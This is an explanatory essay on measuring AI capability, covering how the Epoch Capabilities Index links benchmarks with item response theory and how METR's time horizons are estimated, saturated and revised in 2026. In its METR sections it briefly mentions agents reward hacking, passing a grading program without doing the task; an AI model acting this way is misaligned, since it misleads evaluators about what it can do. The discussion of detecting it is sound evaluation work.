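Suppose an old benchmark is already on the scale, with a difficulty of 130 and a slope of 0.10. Models P, Q and R take it, and their scores have log odds of 0, 1 and 2. This puts the models 0, 10 and 20 points above the benchmark's difficulty. Q, R and a later model, S, then take a new benchmark. S never took the old one.

| Model | Old benchmark | New benchmark | Capability |
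|---|---|---|---|
| P | 50% | Not tested | 130 |
| Q | 73% | 12% | 140 |
| R | 88% | 50% | 150 |
| S | Not tested | 88% | 160 |

On the new benchmark, Q's score has log odds of −2 and R's has log odds of 0. That gives two equations:

α(140 − D) = −2 and α(150 − D) = 0

The second gives D = 150, and the first then gives α = 0.20. S scored 88%, so it is 2/0.20 = 10 points above the new benchmark's difficulty, at 160. P and S have no benchmark in common, but they can still be compared on the scale, where they are 30 points apart. The new test is also more sensitive at the top. S beats R by 38 percentage points on it, but the formula predicts that S would score 95% on the old benchmark, only seven percentage points more than R.

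The calculation needed both Q and R because a new benchmark adds two unknowns, its difficulty and its slope. If only R had taken both tests, its 50% score would set the new difficulty at 150 but would be consistent with any slope. S would then be at 160 with a slope of 0.20, or at 170 with a slope of 0.10. If no model had taken both tests, there would be no data linking the two benchmarks.

The shared models also should not score near 0% or 100%. Ho and colleagues suspect that their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models do well on them and most results come from the flat bottom of the curve.

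In practice no score fits the curve exactly, so researchers estimate all the model and benchmark values together. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible pairs. They estimated one capability per model and two numbers per benchmark, 255 unknowns in all, so there were about five scores per unknown. They used least squares, choosing the values that minimised the sum of squared gaps between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty for extreme values. They left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks.

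### Setting the zero and the unit

As with Elo ratings, the scores alone can't determine where zero is on the scale, because the formula uses only the difference C − D. They can't determine the size of a point either, because doubling all the capabilities and difficulties while halving all the slopes leaves every prediction the same.

Ho and colleagues removed this freedom by giving WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1.81 and GPT-5 scored 2.65. The ECI instead fixes these two models at 130 and 150:

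ECI = 130 + 20 × (C − C_Sonnet) / (C_GPT-5 − C_Sonnet)

One unit on the original scale therefore equals 20/0.84, or about 24 ECI points. OpenAI's o3 scored 2.51 on the original scale, which converts to 146.7 ECI points. A later table from Epoch AI lists it at 146.8.

Epoch AI describes ECI values as meaningless in isolation but treats the differences between them as meaningful. In theory, a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. This equivalence depends on the logistic curve, on which each extra point multiplies a model's odds of success on a given benchmark by the same factor. A different curve could keep the models in the same order but change the differences between their scores.

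*General capability*, an essay on measuring AI, argues that no existing measure is a good vertical axis for plotting AI capability. Progress looks like a shallow straight line on the ECI and like exponential growth on other measures. This problem has little effect on rankings, but it matters for any claim that progress has sped up, because that claim compares distances on the scale.

### The change to a Bayesian model

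In November 2026 Epoch switched to a Bayesian model for estimating the index. It had previously measured uncertainty by resampling the data and refitting the index hundreds of times. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, with Emilia Álvarez, 2026) lists the benefits as better-justified uncertainty estimates and direct comparisons between models.

A Bayesian model starts with a range of possible values for each unknown and uses the data to estimate which are plausible. Epoch gives capabilities and difficulties wide, flat starting ranges, so the benchmark scores largely determine the estimates. It estimates the typical spread of slopes from all the benchmarks together, which keeps a benchmark with few results from getting an extreme slope. An AI model's published ECI is the mean of its plausible values, with a 90% interval.

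The new method also changes how the index treats a score that misses the curve. Least squares gives a five-point miss the same weight at 50% as at 98%. Epoch now uses a beta distribution, which covers only values between 0 and 1 and gets narrower near both ends:

standard deviation = 2σ × √(μ(1 − μ))

Here μ is the expected score from the logistic curve and σ is the benchmark's noise level, which Epoch estimates separately for each benchmark. If σ is 0.10, the standard deviation is 10 percentage points at an expected score of 50% and 2.8 points at 98%. A score five points below the expected one is therefore common when the expected score is 50% but unusual when it is 98%.

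The beta distribution can't handle a score of exactly 0% or 100%, so Epoch changes these to 0.1% and 99.9%. The title of a November post by Tim H (2026), *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, identifies a weakness in this step, and the formula shows how it can arise. The full distribution is

Beta(μk, (1 − μ)k), with k = (1 − 4σ²) / 4σ²

If σ is 0.10, k is 24. Suppose a model gets a perfect score, and compare an expected score of 99% with one of 90% as explanations. Recording the result as 99.99% instead of 99.9% multiplies the likelihood of the first explanation relative to the second by about 145, even though the model's answers are the same. A benchmark average can't show which cut-off is right. The choice probably affects strong models most, because they have the most perfect scores.

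Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its rescaled scores are between 0.1 and 0.9. A model that qualifies keeps all its scores, including the extreme ones. (The list of included benchmarks gives a looser rule of any four scores, like the one in the original paper.) The stricter rule excludes models whose results show only that they are far above or far below the level of the benchmarks. It also prevents a very strong model from getting an ECI until at least four benchmarks are hard enough for it, so the maintainers have to keep finding harder tests even though the scale has no maximum.

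*A benchmark is a sensor* illustrates how much precision a benchmark loses as it saturates. In its simplified version of the ECI, a score of 50% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath puts a model at 161.6, give or take 0.75, while a score of 95% puts it at 176, give or take 4.

### Why the anchors have no error bars

The scores of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 have no uncertainty in the index because Epoch uses these two models to fix the scale. The Bayesian method produces thousands of plausible sets of values, called draws, and Epoch rescales each one so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

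Suppose that in one draw the anchors have raw values of 1.0 and 3.0 and a new model has 4.0. Rescaling sets the anchors to 130 and 150, which puts the new model at 160. In another draw the anchors are at 1.2 and 2.8 and the new model is at 4.1, which becomes about 166. Because the anchors are set to 130 and 150 both times, all the uncertainty about them moves into the new model's score.

A model's interval therefore describes its position relative to the anchors, and it tends to be wider for models further from them. The older method had the same property. In Epoch AI's data from 1 September 2026, o3 scored 147 with a 90% interval 3.2 points wide, while Claude Fable 5 scored 162 with an interval 6.4 points wide. Saturated benchmarks probably contributed to the difference.

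The draws also allow direct comparisons between models. If one model is ahead of another in 3,600 of 4,000 draws, the probability that it is more capable is 90%, assuming the statistical model is right. This probability can't be calculated from the two models' separate intervals, because their errors are often shared. If the index overestimates a benchmark's difficulty, it overrates both models that took it, and much of that error cancels in the comparison.

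The change makes some comparisons with earlier scores uncertain. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* on 11 November that Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174, higher than the earlier trend for reasoning models would have predicted. Epoch's published trend line, based on September data and the old method, reached about 168 by then, with a 90% prediction interval of roughly 164 to 174. Readers can't tell how much of the six-point gap comes from the model and how much from the new calculation.

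### Tests of the original index

Ho and colleagues first checked how well one number per model described the data. The predictions explained 71% of the variation on average on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% on those with more than 40. The method had already used these scores, so the check shows that it describes past results well but is weaker evidence that it would predict new ones. Some of the errors followed a pattern. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images.

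A more demanding test used METR's time horizons. A time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model is predicted to complete half the time. Ho and colleagues related capability to the logarithm of the time horizon for about 60% of the models, then used that relationship to predict the time horizons of the rest. Capability explained 85% of the variation. GPQA Diamond alone explained 75%, and the median for the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 62%. FrontierMath explained 97%, but for only about ten models. Pooling benchmarks gave better predictions than a typical single benchmark. The current ECI includes METR's time horizons among its 59 benchmarks, so repeating the test with current scores would be partly circular.

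They also tested whether the scale could detect a sudden acceleration. In simulations where the speed of progress doubled, their method detected the change within two to three months under moderate noise. But when they simulated steady progress, it falsely detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average. They recommend treating a detection as a reason to investigate.

### Faster progress since 2024

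On real data, the same method found that progress sped up by a factor of 1.95 in April 2024, just under the threshold of 2 that Ho and colleagues had set. Because the simulations produced so many false alarms, this would be weak evidence by itself, but Epoch has since run two more analyses. The table converts the original units into ECI points.

| Analysis | Slower rate (points a year) | Faster rate (points a year) | Dividing line |
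|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 8.4 | 16.4 | April 2024 |
| Epoch AI, models to December 2025 | 8.3 | 15.5 | 8 April 2024 |
| Epoch AI, data from September 2026 | 6 | 14 | Non-reasoning against reasoning models |

For the second analysis, Epoch AI took the 17 models that had set a new record on release and compared the fit of a single straight line with that of two joined lines. Two lines fitted better, even after a penalty for their extra flexibility, and did so in 90% of resampled datasets under one common criterion and about 80% under a stricter one. The 90% interval was 1.3 to 3.1 times for the speed-up and March 2023 to August 2024 for its date.

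Some acceleration is therefore likely, but the data don't establish its size or when it began. Epoch didn't test a smooth exponential curve, which could also look like two straight lines over four years.

For the third analysis, Epoch AI separated reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, from the rest. OpenAI released the first reasoning model in September 2024. The explanation is plausible, and it fits a forecast in the original paper, which used only data up to that month and slightly underestimated progress over the following year. But the three analyses share most of their data, and all assume that an ECI point means the same amount of progress at every level.

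### Benchmark averages and single items

The ECI uses a model's average score on each benchmark, whereas item response theory normally uses the result on every question. Ho and colleagues chose averages because they wanted to include a wide variety of benchmarks, many of which don't publish results for individual questions.

One drawback is that the weights depend on how maintainers group questions into benchmarks. If Epoch split a benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty and entered both, its questions would count roughly twice as much, without any new data. Averages also don't show which questions a new version shares with the old one. Epoch enters the two versions of FrontierMath as separate benchmarks, and uses only the second if a model has taken both. With results for individual questions, the unchanged problems could serve as anchors between versions.

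Fitting results on individual questions also handles perfect scores better. If a model has a probability p of solving each of 500 equally hard questions, the chance that it solves them all is p⁵⁰⁰, so the researcher can use a score of 100% without changing it to 99.9%.

They also let researchers give different models different questions. As Truong and colleagues point out, an average on a subset of questions depends on both the model's ability and the subset's difficulty. If one model scores 80% on questions with a difficulty of 0 and another scores 50% on questions with a difficulty of 1.39, both have an ability of 1.39 in a Rasch model, where every slope is 1.

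Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, explains why the Rasch model has a special status here. If two models with abilities θ₁ and θ₂ answer a question of difficulty b, the difference in their log odds is

(θ₁ − b) − (θ₂ − b) = θ₁ − θ₂

If all questions have the same slope, subtracting two models' log-odds of answering a question correctly cancels its difficulty, so the comparison doesn't depend on which question they both answered. If slopes differ, the difference in log-odds is a(θ₁ − θ₂), where θ₁ and θ₂ are the models' abilities, and it varies with the question's slope, a.

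These advantages depend on reliable estimates for each item, which are hard to get from AI data. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) warn in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* that AI benchmark data often differ from the human test data that the usual methods assume. The SAT's 1941 reference group had more than 10,000 people, while Truong and colleagues had only 172 models. Many models are also closely related and tend to fail the same questions, so 172 models provide less information than 172 unrelated test-takers would. An average over hundreds of questions is cruder but much less noisy than one model's answer to one question.

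### Other continuous scales

Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* describes the Progress Index, which dates from October 2026, as an item response theory estimate of general capability across the company's own evaluations. The company charts progress over time with this index and still uses the Intelligence Index to show each laboratory's leading model. NAEP similarly uses two series.

The main difference from the ECI is the source of the data. Artificial Analysis runs a common set of tests itself, which makes the results more uniform. Epoch AI combines its own tests with outside leaderboards and developers' reports, so it can cover more kinds of benchmark, but the test conditions vary and developers may report only flattering results. Epoch runs its own evaluations partly to limit that bias. It also warns that developers can train for particular benchmarks. There is some evidence that developers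 of open-weight models do this more aggressively, in which case the ECI would understate the gap between open-weight and closed models.

xbench, which the investment firm HongShan introduced in 2025, applies the idea to AI agents. It updates its tasks regularly and uses item response theory to track growth in ability across the updates. Linking is harder here than for plain language models, because an agent is often a commercial product that changes without notice. The version that took last year's tasks may not exist any more, so it can't take this year's.

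The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that evaluates AI models, has also used item-response methods. A government evaluator can run every model under the same conditions and keep the questions secret, which suits fitting these methods to individual questions. Outsiders can't check such a scale without the results for each question, but the evaluator could publish those without publishing the questions.

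Two scales can have the same name and formula but still not be comparable. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on Anthropic's documentation for Claude Mythos Preview, describes Anthropic's internal version of the index, which covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them private. Few results connect the private benchmarks to the public ones, so a score on Anthropic's version can't be read as a score on Epoch's. Most of the benchmarks were too easy for Claude Mythos Preview, which widened the uncertainty in its score.

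### Why old scores move

Epoch estimates all the models and benchmarks together, so new results can change the score of a model that nobody has retested. In the earlier example, suppose R does better than expected on a third benchmark, and the new fit raises its capability score from 150 to 152. The old benchmark now looks harder, since a more capable model got the same 88% on it. If that benchmark's estimated difficulty rises by one point and its slope stays the same, P's score also rises by one point, even with the same answers.

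The table compares scores from two of Epoch's datasets, both from before the Bayesian change.

| Model | Models to December 2025 | Data from 1 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Coder 1.3B | 51.7 | 62.9 |
| LLaMA-7B | 91.4 | 96.0 |
| Llama 3-70B | 119.1 | 122.6 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 125.8 | 126.2 |
| GPT-5 mini | 144.2 | 145.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 152.0 | 153.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 154.0 | 153.1 |

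The weakest models' scores changed most. These models are far below both anchors and already had wide intervals. Changes near the top were small but put GPT-5.2 ahead of Gemini 3 Pro, although the gap between them is well within the error in both datasets. Refitting isn't the only cause of these changes, since the first dataset also included models from before 2023, and some models may have gained new benchmark results by September.

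Revisions like these usually improve the estimates because they use more evidence, but they are awkward for anyone who needs a fixed score. If a regulation applied to every model scoring above 150, a model could cross that threshold because a competing model took a new test.

Alternatively, test makers can use fixed-parameter calibration, in which they estimate the difficulty and slope of the existing items once and then hold those values constant. They use the fixed values to estimate the ability of new test-takers and the difficulty and slope of new items. The example with models P to S did this by keeping the old benchmark at a difficulty of 130 and a slope of 0.10. An old model's score then changes only if it takes another test.

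The drawback is that early mistakes become permanent. If Epoch fixed a new benchmark's difficulty when hardly any model could do it, and the estimate was five points too high, a later model judged mainly on that benchmark would be overrated by about the same amount. Joint refitting would gradually correct the estimate as better results came in.

Contamination distorts capability estimates under both methods. Suppose a benchmark with a slope of 0.10 leaks, raising a new model's score from 50% to 73%. If the difficulty is fixed and the model has no other results, its estimated capability rises by ten points even though its actual capability hasn't changed. Joint refitting may lower the benchmark's estimated difficulty as more models benefit from the leak, which reduces the inflation but also lowers the capability estimates of older models that did well before the leak. Maintainers need to detect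 the leak and remove the affected results, or treat the benchmark as a new one from the date of the leak.

Maintainers can also publish scores on both a fixed version of the scale and a continuously refitted one. The fixed version, dated and archived with its benchmark parameters, would serve contracts, regulations and anyone quoting a past result. The refitted version would give the best current estimate for research on trends. Scoring the same models on both would show how far the fixed version had drifted from the refitted one and when it needed replacing.

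## Measuring tasks in human working time

The ECI takes its scale from two AI models, so a score of 160 means little to anyone who doesn't know what Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 can do. Researchers can instead rate each task by how long a skilled person needs to complete it, and report a model's ability as a length of time. When models master the one-hour tasks, researchers can add ten-hour tasks without changing the unit.

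In March 2025, METR introduced the 50% time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). It is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. A shorter METR article of the same name (2025) gives two reasons to use it. How long a task took humans strongly predicted whether a model could do it, and models almost always succeeded on the shortest tasks. AI agents also seemed to have more trouble stringing many steps together than with the skill or knowledge needed for any one step, so longer tasks should be harder for them.

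Measuring ability in human working time limits coverage to tasks that somebody has timed or whose length an expert can estimate. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that the ECI can combine many benchmarks because it doesn't tie ability to an outside quantity.

### From human timings to a time horizon

METR starts with self-contained tasks that a program can grade, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Version 1.1 of its suite has 157 tasks from HCAST, 66 very short software tasks, and five research-engineering tasks from RE-Bench. The shortest takes a person about a second, and none takes more than 30 hours.

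METR pays professionals with about five years' relevant experience to do the tasks while being timed, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. If two people succeed, one in 2 hours and one in 8, the length is √(2 × 8) = 4 hours. For tasks without a reliable human time, METR uses an expert's estimate or the time from a quality check.

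Next, an AI agent attempts each task several times, usually six or eight. A program marks each attempt as a success or a failure. Reviewers also look for reward hacking, in which an agent satisfies the grading program without doing the task.

Finally, METR fits a curve to each model's results:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here t is the task's length, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β is the slope. This is the logistic curve of item response theory, with the logarithm of human time in place of difficulty. Because of the logarithm, the step from 10 to 20 minutes is as large as the step from 10 to 20 hours. Similar tasks belong to families, and each task's weight is one divided by the square root of its family's size, so a family of 16 tasks counts as much as four unrelated ones.

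If h is 2 hours and β is 1, the curve predicts success on 80% of attempts at 30-minute tasks, 50% at 2-hour tasks and 20% at 8-hour tasks. The length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time is

80% time horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

With a slope of 0.6 instead of 1, the 50% horizon is still 2 hours, but the 80% horizon falls from 30 minutes to 12. METR plots the horizons against the models' release dates and reports how long the horizon takes to double.

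METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon refers to how long a task takes people, not how long the model works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on two-hour tasks overall, but its success rate varies from task to task. When GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, it always succeeded on roughly a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The people METR timed were new to each task, so an employee who already knows the project might finish much sooner.

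### From version 1.0 to version 1.1

METR released version 1.1 of the suite in January 2026. It added 73 tasks and removed 15, taking the total from 170 to 228. It also updated 53 tasks: it changed the definition of 27, the human time of 13, and both of these for another 13. Most removals and changes dealt with confusing instructions, faulty scoring or tasks that were easy to reward-hack. METR also moved from Vivaria, the software it had built to run evaluations, to Inspect, a widely used system from the UK AI Security Institute.

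METR re-estimated the horizons of 14 of the 33 models that had estimates under version 1.0. Some of the others were no longer available, some would have needed major changes to the software that gives them tools, and some had been too weak at release to affect the trend. The table shows how six estimates changed.

| Model | Version 1.0 (minutes) | Version 1.1 (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
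| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

Under version 1.1, estimated horizons fell for older models and rose for newer ones, so the trend got steeper. Between the first GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, the horizon doubled 5.7 times under version 1.0 and 6.5 times under version 1.1. For models released since 2023, the estimated doubling time fell from 165 days to 131, which raises the implied growth per year from 4.6-fold to almost sevenfold.

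The change in software explains little of this. METR ran five models on the old tasks in both systems, and the differences went both ways. For example, o3's horizon fell from 94 minutes to 78 in Inspect, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164. On the new suite, each of three models had nearly the same horizon in both systems.

METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, because it had no strict rule for choosing them. Both versions measured tasks in hours of human work, but their hour-long tasks differed. A fixed unit therefore doesn't guarantee comparable scores, and maintainers also need to keep the mix of tasks steady or measure how changing it affects scores.

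### How the suite lost sensitivity in 2026

Version 1.1 had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14, which made estimates for the strongest models more precise. For example, the upper limit of Claude Opus 4.5's 95% interval fell from 4.4 times its estimated horizon to 2.3 times.

The improvement was soon too small. In March 2026, after correcting a mistake in its curve fitting, METR put Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. That interval spans 3.6 doublings, or almost 16 months of progress at a doubling time of 131 days. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that, of the suite's 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours, the model solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably. Cotra, who works at METR, describes the suite as nearly saturated.

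In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The scale still had no maximum, but the suite had no tasks longer than 30 hours for measuring higher values.

With so few hard tasks, the estimates depended heavily on how METR analysed the data. The table shows how they changed when METR varied its method in March 2026.

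| Change in analysis | Effect on 50% horizons | Effect on 80% horizons |
|---|---|---|
| Removing a mistaken penalty on steep slopes | Up to 20% lower for recent models | Generally higher |
| Using other reasonable curves | Up to 35% lower for recent models | Up to 100% higher |
| Excluding public tasks | 40% lower for Claude Opus 4.6; little change for most others | Lower for most recent models |
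| Treating all tasks over 8 hours as 8-hour tasks | 10–15% lower for recent models | Smaller effect |
| Correcting for noise in task lengths | Perhaps 30% lower for the strongest models, but anywhere from 0% to 60% | Perhaps 20% higher, but anywhere from 0% to 50% |

When METR counted all of Claude Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes as successes, the model's estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its score had improved. The original results included occasional failures on these short tasks, where a steep curve would predict almost certain success. Fitting those failures required a shallower curve, which reached 50% at a longer task length. The suite had hardly any tasks much longer than 12 hours to constrain the other end of the curve.

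METR (2026) had already described a related problem in a note on the method's limitations. A two-parameter curve can't adjust its top and bottom separately, so improving on very hard tasks can lower a model's 80% horizon. METR said a more flexible curve would be better, but that it had kept the simple one partly because it was easy to understand.

Most of these changes leave the horizon inside its published interval, but the interval is so wide that this is weak reassurance. METR considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than the choice of curve. The 40% drop from excluding public tasks came almost entirely from removing the five RE-Bench tasks, on which Claude Opus 4.6 did very well. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on them.

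Forecasts are even less certain. In *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss (2026) fitted four growth models to the version 1.1 data and found that they matched it about equally well but gave very different forecasts.

### The November 2026 update

METR replaced the saturated suite on 20 November 2026, when an update by Kinniment and colleagues introduced TH2. The new suite has tasks that should take people far longer than the original ones, as well as more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months.

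That doubling time, about 110 days, means tenfold growth in a year. It is shorter than version 1.1's 131 days for models since 2023 but longer than its 89 days for models since 2024, so whether progress has sped up depends on which period is used for comparison. In January 2026, Cotra forecast that the best horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40. By March she had raised her estimate to over 100 hours. A 40-hour working week is at the top of her January range but well below her March estimate.

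Timing people on tasks this long is very expensive. If four people each spend 40 hours on a task, METR has to pay for 160 hours of skilled work, and more if some of them fail. Kinniment and colleagues therefore treat difficulty estimation and human timing together when describing their method. They also report MCI, an index they model separately from the time horizon.

The update also tested models on tasks that require judgment, such as designing evaluations, where a program can't check the answer. Models did poorly on these. Newsroom America links this weakness to training. Reinforcement learning works well in coding and mathematics, where a program can check solutions, but is harder to apply to tasks like choosing a research direction, where success is ill-defined or takes a long time to confirm. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised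 that models fell short on open-ended work. A week-long horizon on tasks with checkable answers therefore doesn't show that a model can do week-long tasks that require judgment.

METR-style time horizons may not carry over to ordinary research work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared them with figures from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. At an 80% success rate, the METR-style horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. The exact ratios deserve little weight, because Naam inferred the METR-style horizons from the models' ECI scores and 80% horizons are especially sensitive to the choice of curve.

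A large gap is still credible. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when graders judged the work as a whole instead of running an automatic check. It expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. More damagingly, Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. If that continues, METR's doubling time won't describe progress on this kind of work, even after a correction for the lower starting point.

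### Whether longer tasks are harder

METR's curve assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on version 1.1 with 228 tasks and 26 models. They replaced the logarithm of human time in the formula with a flexible function f, which converts human time to difficulty and can rise quickly in some places and slowly in others:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × f(log₂ t)

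Here α is the model's ability. METR's version is the special case in which f is a straight line. In their fullest statistical model, a task can also be harder or easier than average for its length, and related tasks can share part of that deviation.

The fitted function is close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes, where longer tasks are hardly any harder for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

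A hypothetical example shows how much this can distort the scale. Suppose difficulty rises by 0.1 units with each doubling of human time between 2 and 30 minutes, and by 1 unit with each doubling above 30 minutes. Since 30 minutes is 3.9 doublings above 2 minutes, a model needs to gain only 0.39 units of ability to extend its horizon from 2 minutes to 30. Above 30 minutes, the same gain would lengthen its horizon by only 31%.

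The new curves predicted results on held-out task families better than the straight line on all 12 measures that Nguyen and Fithian used. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mainly from the GPT-4 era, and the new horizons for some of these models are outside METR's 95% intervals. For the strongest models, the old and new curves are nearly the same. The flat stretch therefore matters most when comparing today's models with those of 2023 and 2024.

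Nguyen and Fithian also compared their estimates of ability, α, with METR's published horizons. After rescaling, α matched those horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), and more closely than their own recalculated horizons did. METR's chart thus seems to be a good record of ability on its suite, even where the labels in minutes are misleading. Researchers who distrust the labels can plot α instead, but they lose the interpretable unit.

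Human time also leaves out much of what makes an individual task hard. If only length mattered and attempts were independent, about 60% of the sets of repeated attempts at the same task would be all successes or all failures, but the actual figure is 83%. Similarly, GPT-5 solved many tasks of around two hours either every time or never.

The relation can be weaker outside software. Nguyen and Fithian cite work by METR that found little correlation between human time and AI success in understanding videos. They also cite a 2026 study by Matthias Mertens and colleagues that found human time a poor predictor across a wide range of workplace tasks. Nguyen and Fithian warn that f may turn flat or steep again beyond 30 hours. Researchers who assume a straight line would miss such a change, so METR should publish this kind of plot for TH2 before anyone treats a rise from one week to ten weeks as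 equal to a rise from 4 hours to 40.

### Errors in the human times

A time horizon depends on a reference group of people rather than a reference model, much as the SAT's old scale depended on the applicants of 1941. Nguyen and Fithian note that 29% of the tasks in version 1.1 have an expert's estimate instead of a valid measured time. The share is far higher among the long tasks that matter most for measuring current models. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

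METR compared estimated and measured lengths on tasks that had both, and concluded that about 80% of estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. An eight-hour task could therefore be listed in the suite as taking two hours or 32 hours. For a single person's measured time, the factor is about three, and averaging several people's times reduces it.

Random errors like these can still bias the results. METR is more likely to have overestimated the lengths of the tasks it records as longest, just as the top scorers on any noisy test tend to have been lucky. A strong model that solves these tasks therefore appears to have a longer horizon than it does, which is why correcting for noise in METR's March analysis lowered the strongest models' 50% horizons.

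Other errors push the estimates down. METR counts only successful human attempts. If two people finish a task in 2 hours and two more give up after 6, METR records its length as 2 hours, though a typical professional would probably need much longer. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for failed attempts raises horizons by 28% to 47%. It also found that including the uncertainty in the human times widens the horizons' intervals by 14%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

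Yet the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A systematic error mostly cancels out of a growth rate. If all the recorded times are too short by a factor of 2.3, horizons of 2 and 8 hours should be 4.6 and 18.4 hours, but the second is still four times the first. METR's trend is therefore better supported than any single horizon, and it is safer to claim that horizons doubled in four months than that a model can do a 12-hour task.

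This protection fails if the error changes with task length. For example, METR may have given harder tasks to stronger professionals. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this and has asked METR for the data. Suppose these professionals' speed halved the recorded lengths of the long tasks but not of the short ones. A measured rise from 1 hour to 8 hours (three doublings) would really be a rise from 1 hour to 16 (four doublings), and the true doubling time would be a quarter shorter. If the lengths of the long tasks were overestimated instead, the true doubling time would be longer. Most of the long tasks haven't been timed, so nobody can yet tell which error is larger.

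### Tasks that a team can divide

Human time may also stop measuring difficulty when tasks become very long. METR requires each task to be a single coherent piece of work. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems would count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Cotra argues that it is hard to tell whether a large project is a single task or a collection of smaller ones. Several people can't usefully share an hour of debugging, because each step depends on the last, but they can divide up a month of software development and work in parallel. A project that takes one person six months may be little more than a collection of tasks that each take a few weeks.

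If large projects can be divided into smaller tasks, a model that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might be able to work on projects of any size, with some copies managing and others doing the parts. Its measured time horizon could then rise sharply without a comparable gain in ability. Cotra doubts this would work completely, because people on large projects benefit from an intuitive grasp of the whole, and because dividing a six-month project cleanly might take two months. She still expects it to work for a surprisingly large class of software projects.

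One proposal is to rate tasks by how long a large team would need, in calendar time. A project that takes one person 400 working hours but ten people only 60 would count as a 60-hour task. Short tasks would keep their present ratings because extra people don't make them faster, so existing time horizons of about an hour would remain valid. Longer tasks would need new ratings, and few organisations are likely to pay whole teams to repeat a project just to time it.

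## How accurately versions of a benchmark can be linked

Benchmark maintainers disagree about whether scores from an old version and a new one can share a scale. Some, such as Epoch AI, keep a long series by converting scores using models tested on both versions or items that appear in both. Others reset the scale because they doubt that the conversion is accurate enough or think it costs too much.

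*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a test of how well AI agents use computers, restricts comparisons to results from the same official release, because fixes to tasks, websites or software can change scores. *WorkBench Revisited* (2026) likewise compares only models tested on the developers' corrected version of WorkBench, a test of office work. GPT-4, the leading model of 2024, rose from 49% to 57% when re-run on the corrected tasks. That eight-point rise could not be used to convert other models' old scores, because those models might have gained more or less.

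Specialists in human testing have long shared some of these doubts. Equating, the strictest kind of linking, adjusts for small differences in difficulty between editions of one test. In *IRT Equating Methods*, Cook and Eignor (1991) warn that no equating method works well when tests differ markedly in content, difficulty or reliability. This warning matters for AI benchmarks because maintainers usually replace a version to get a much harder one.

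The ECI places models on a common ability scale. This is a less strict goal than making scores interchangeable, and it allows larger differences in difficulty. But Ho and colleagues, who developed the method behind the ECI, acknowledged that approaches to joining different benchmarks "remain largely untested".

### The equation for a link

The simplest link is a straight line:

g(new) = a + b × g(old)

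Here a and b are the line's intercept and slope, not the item parameters of earlier sections. The function g is a transformation suited to the type of score, such as the logarithm for time horizons or log odds for percentages.

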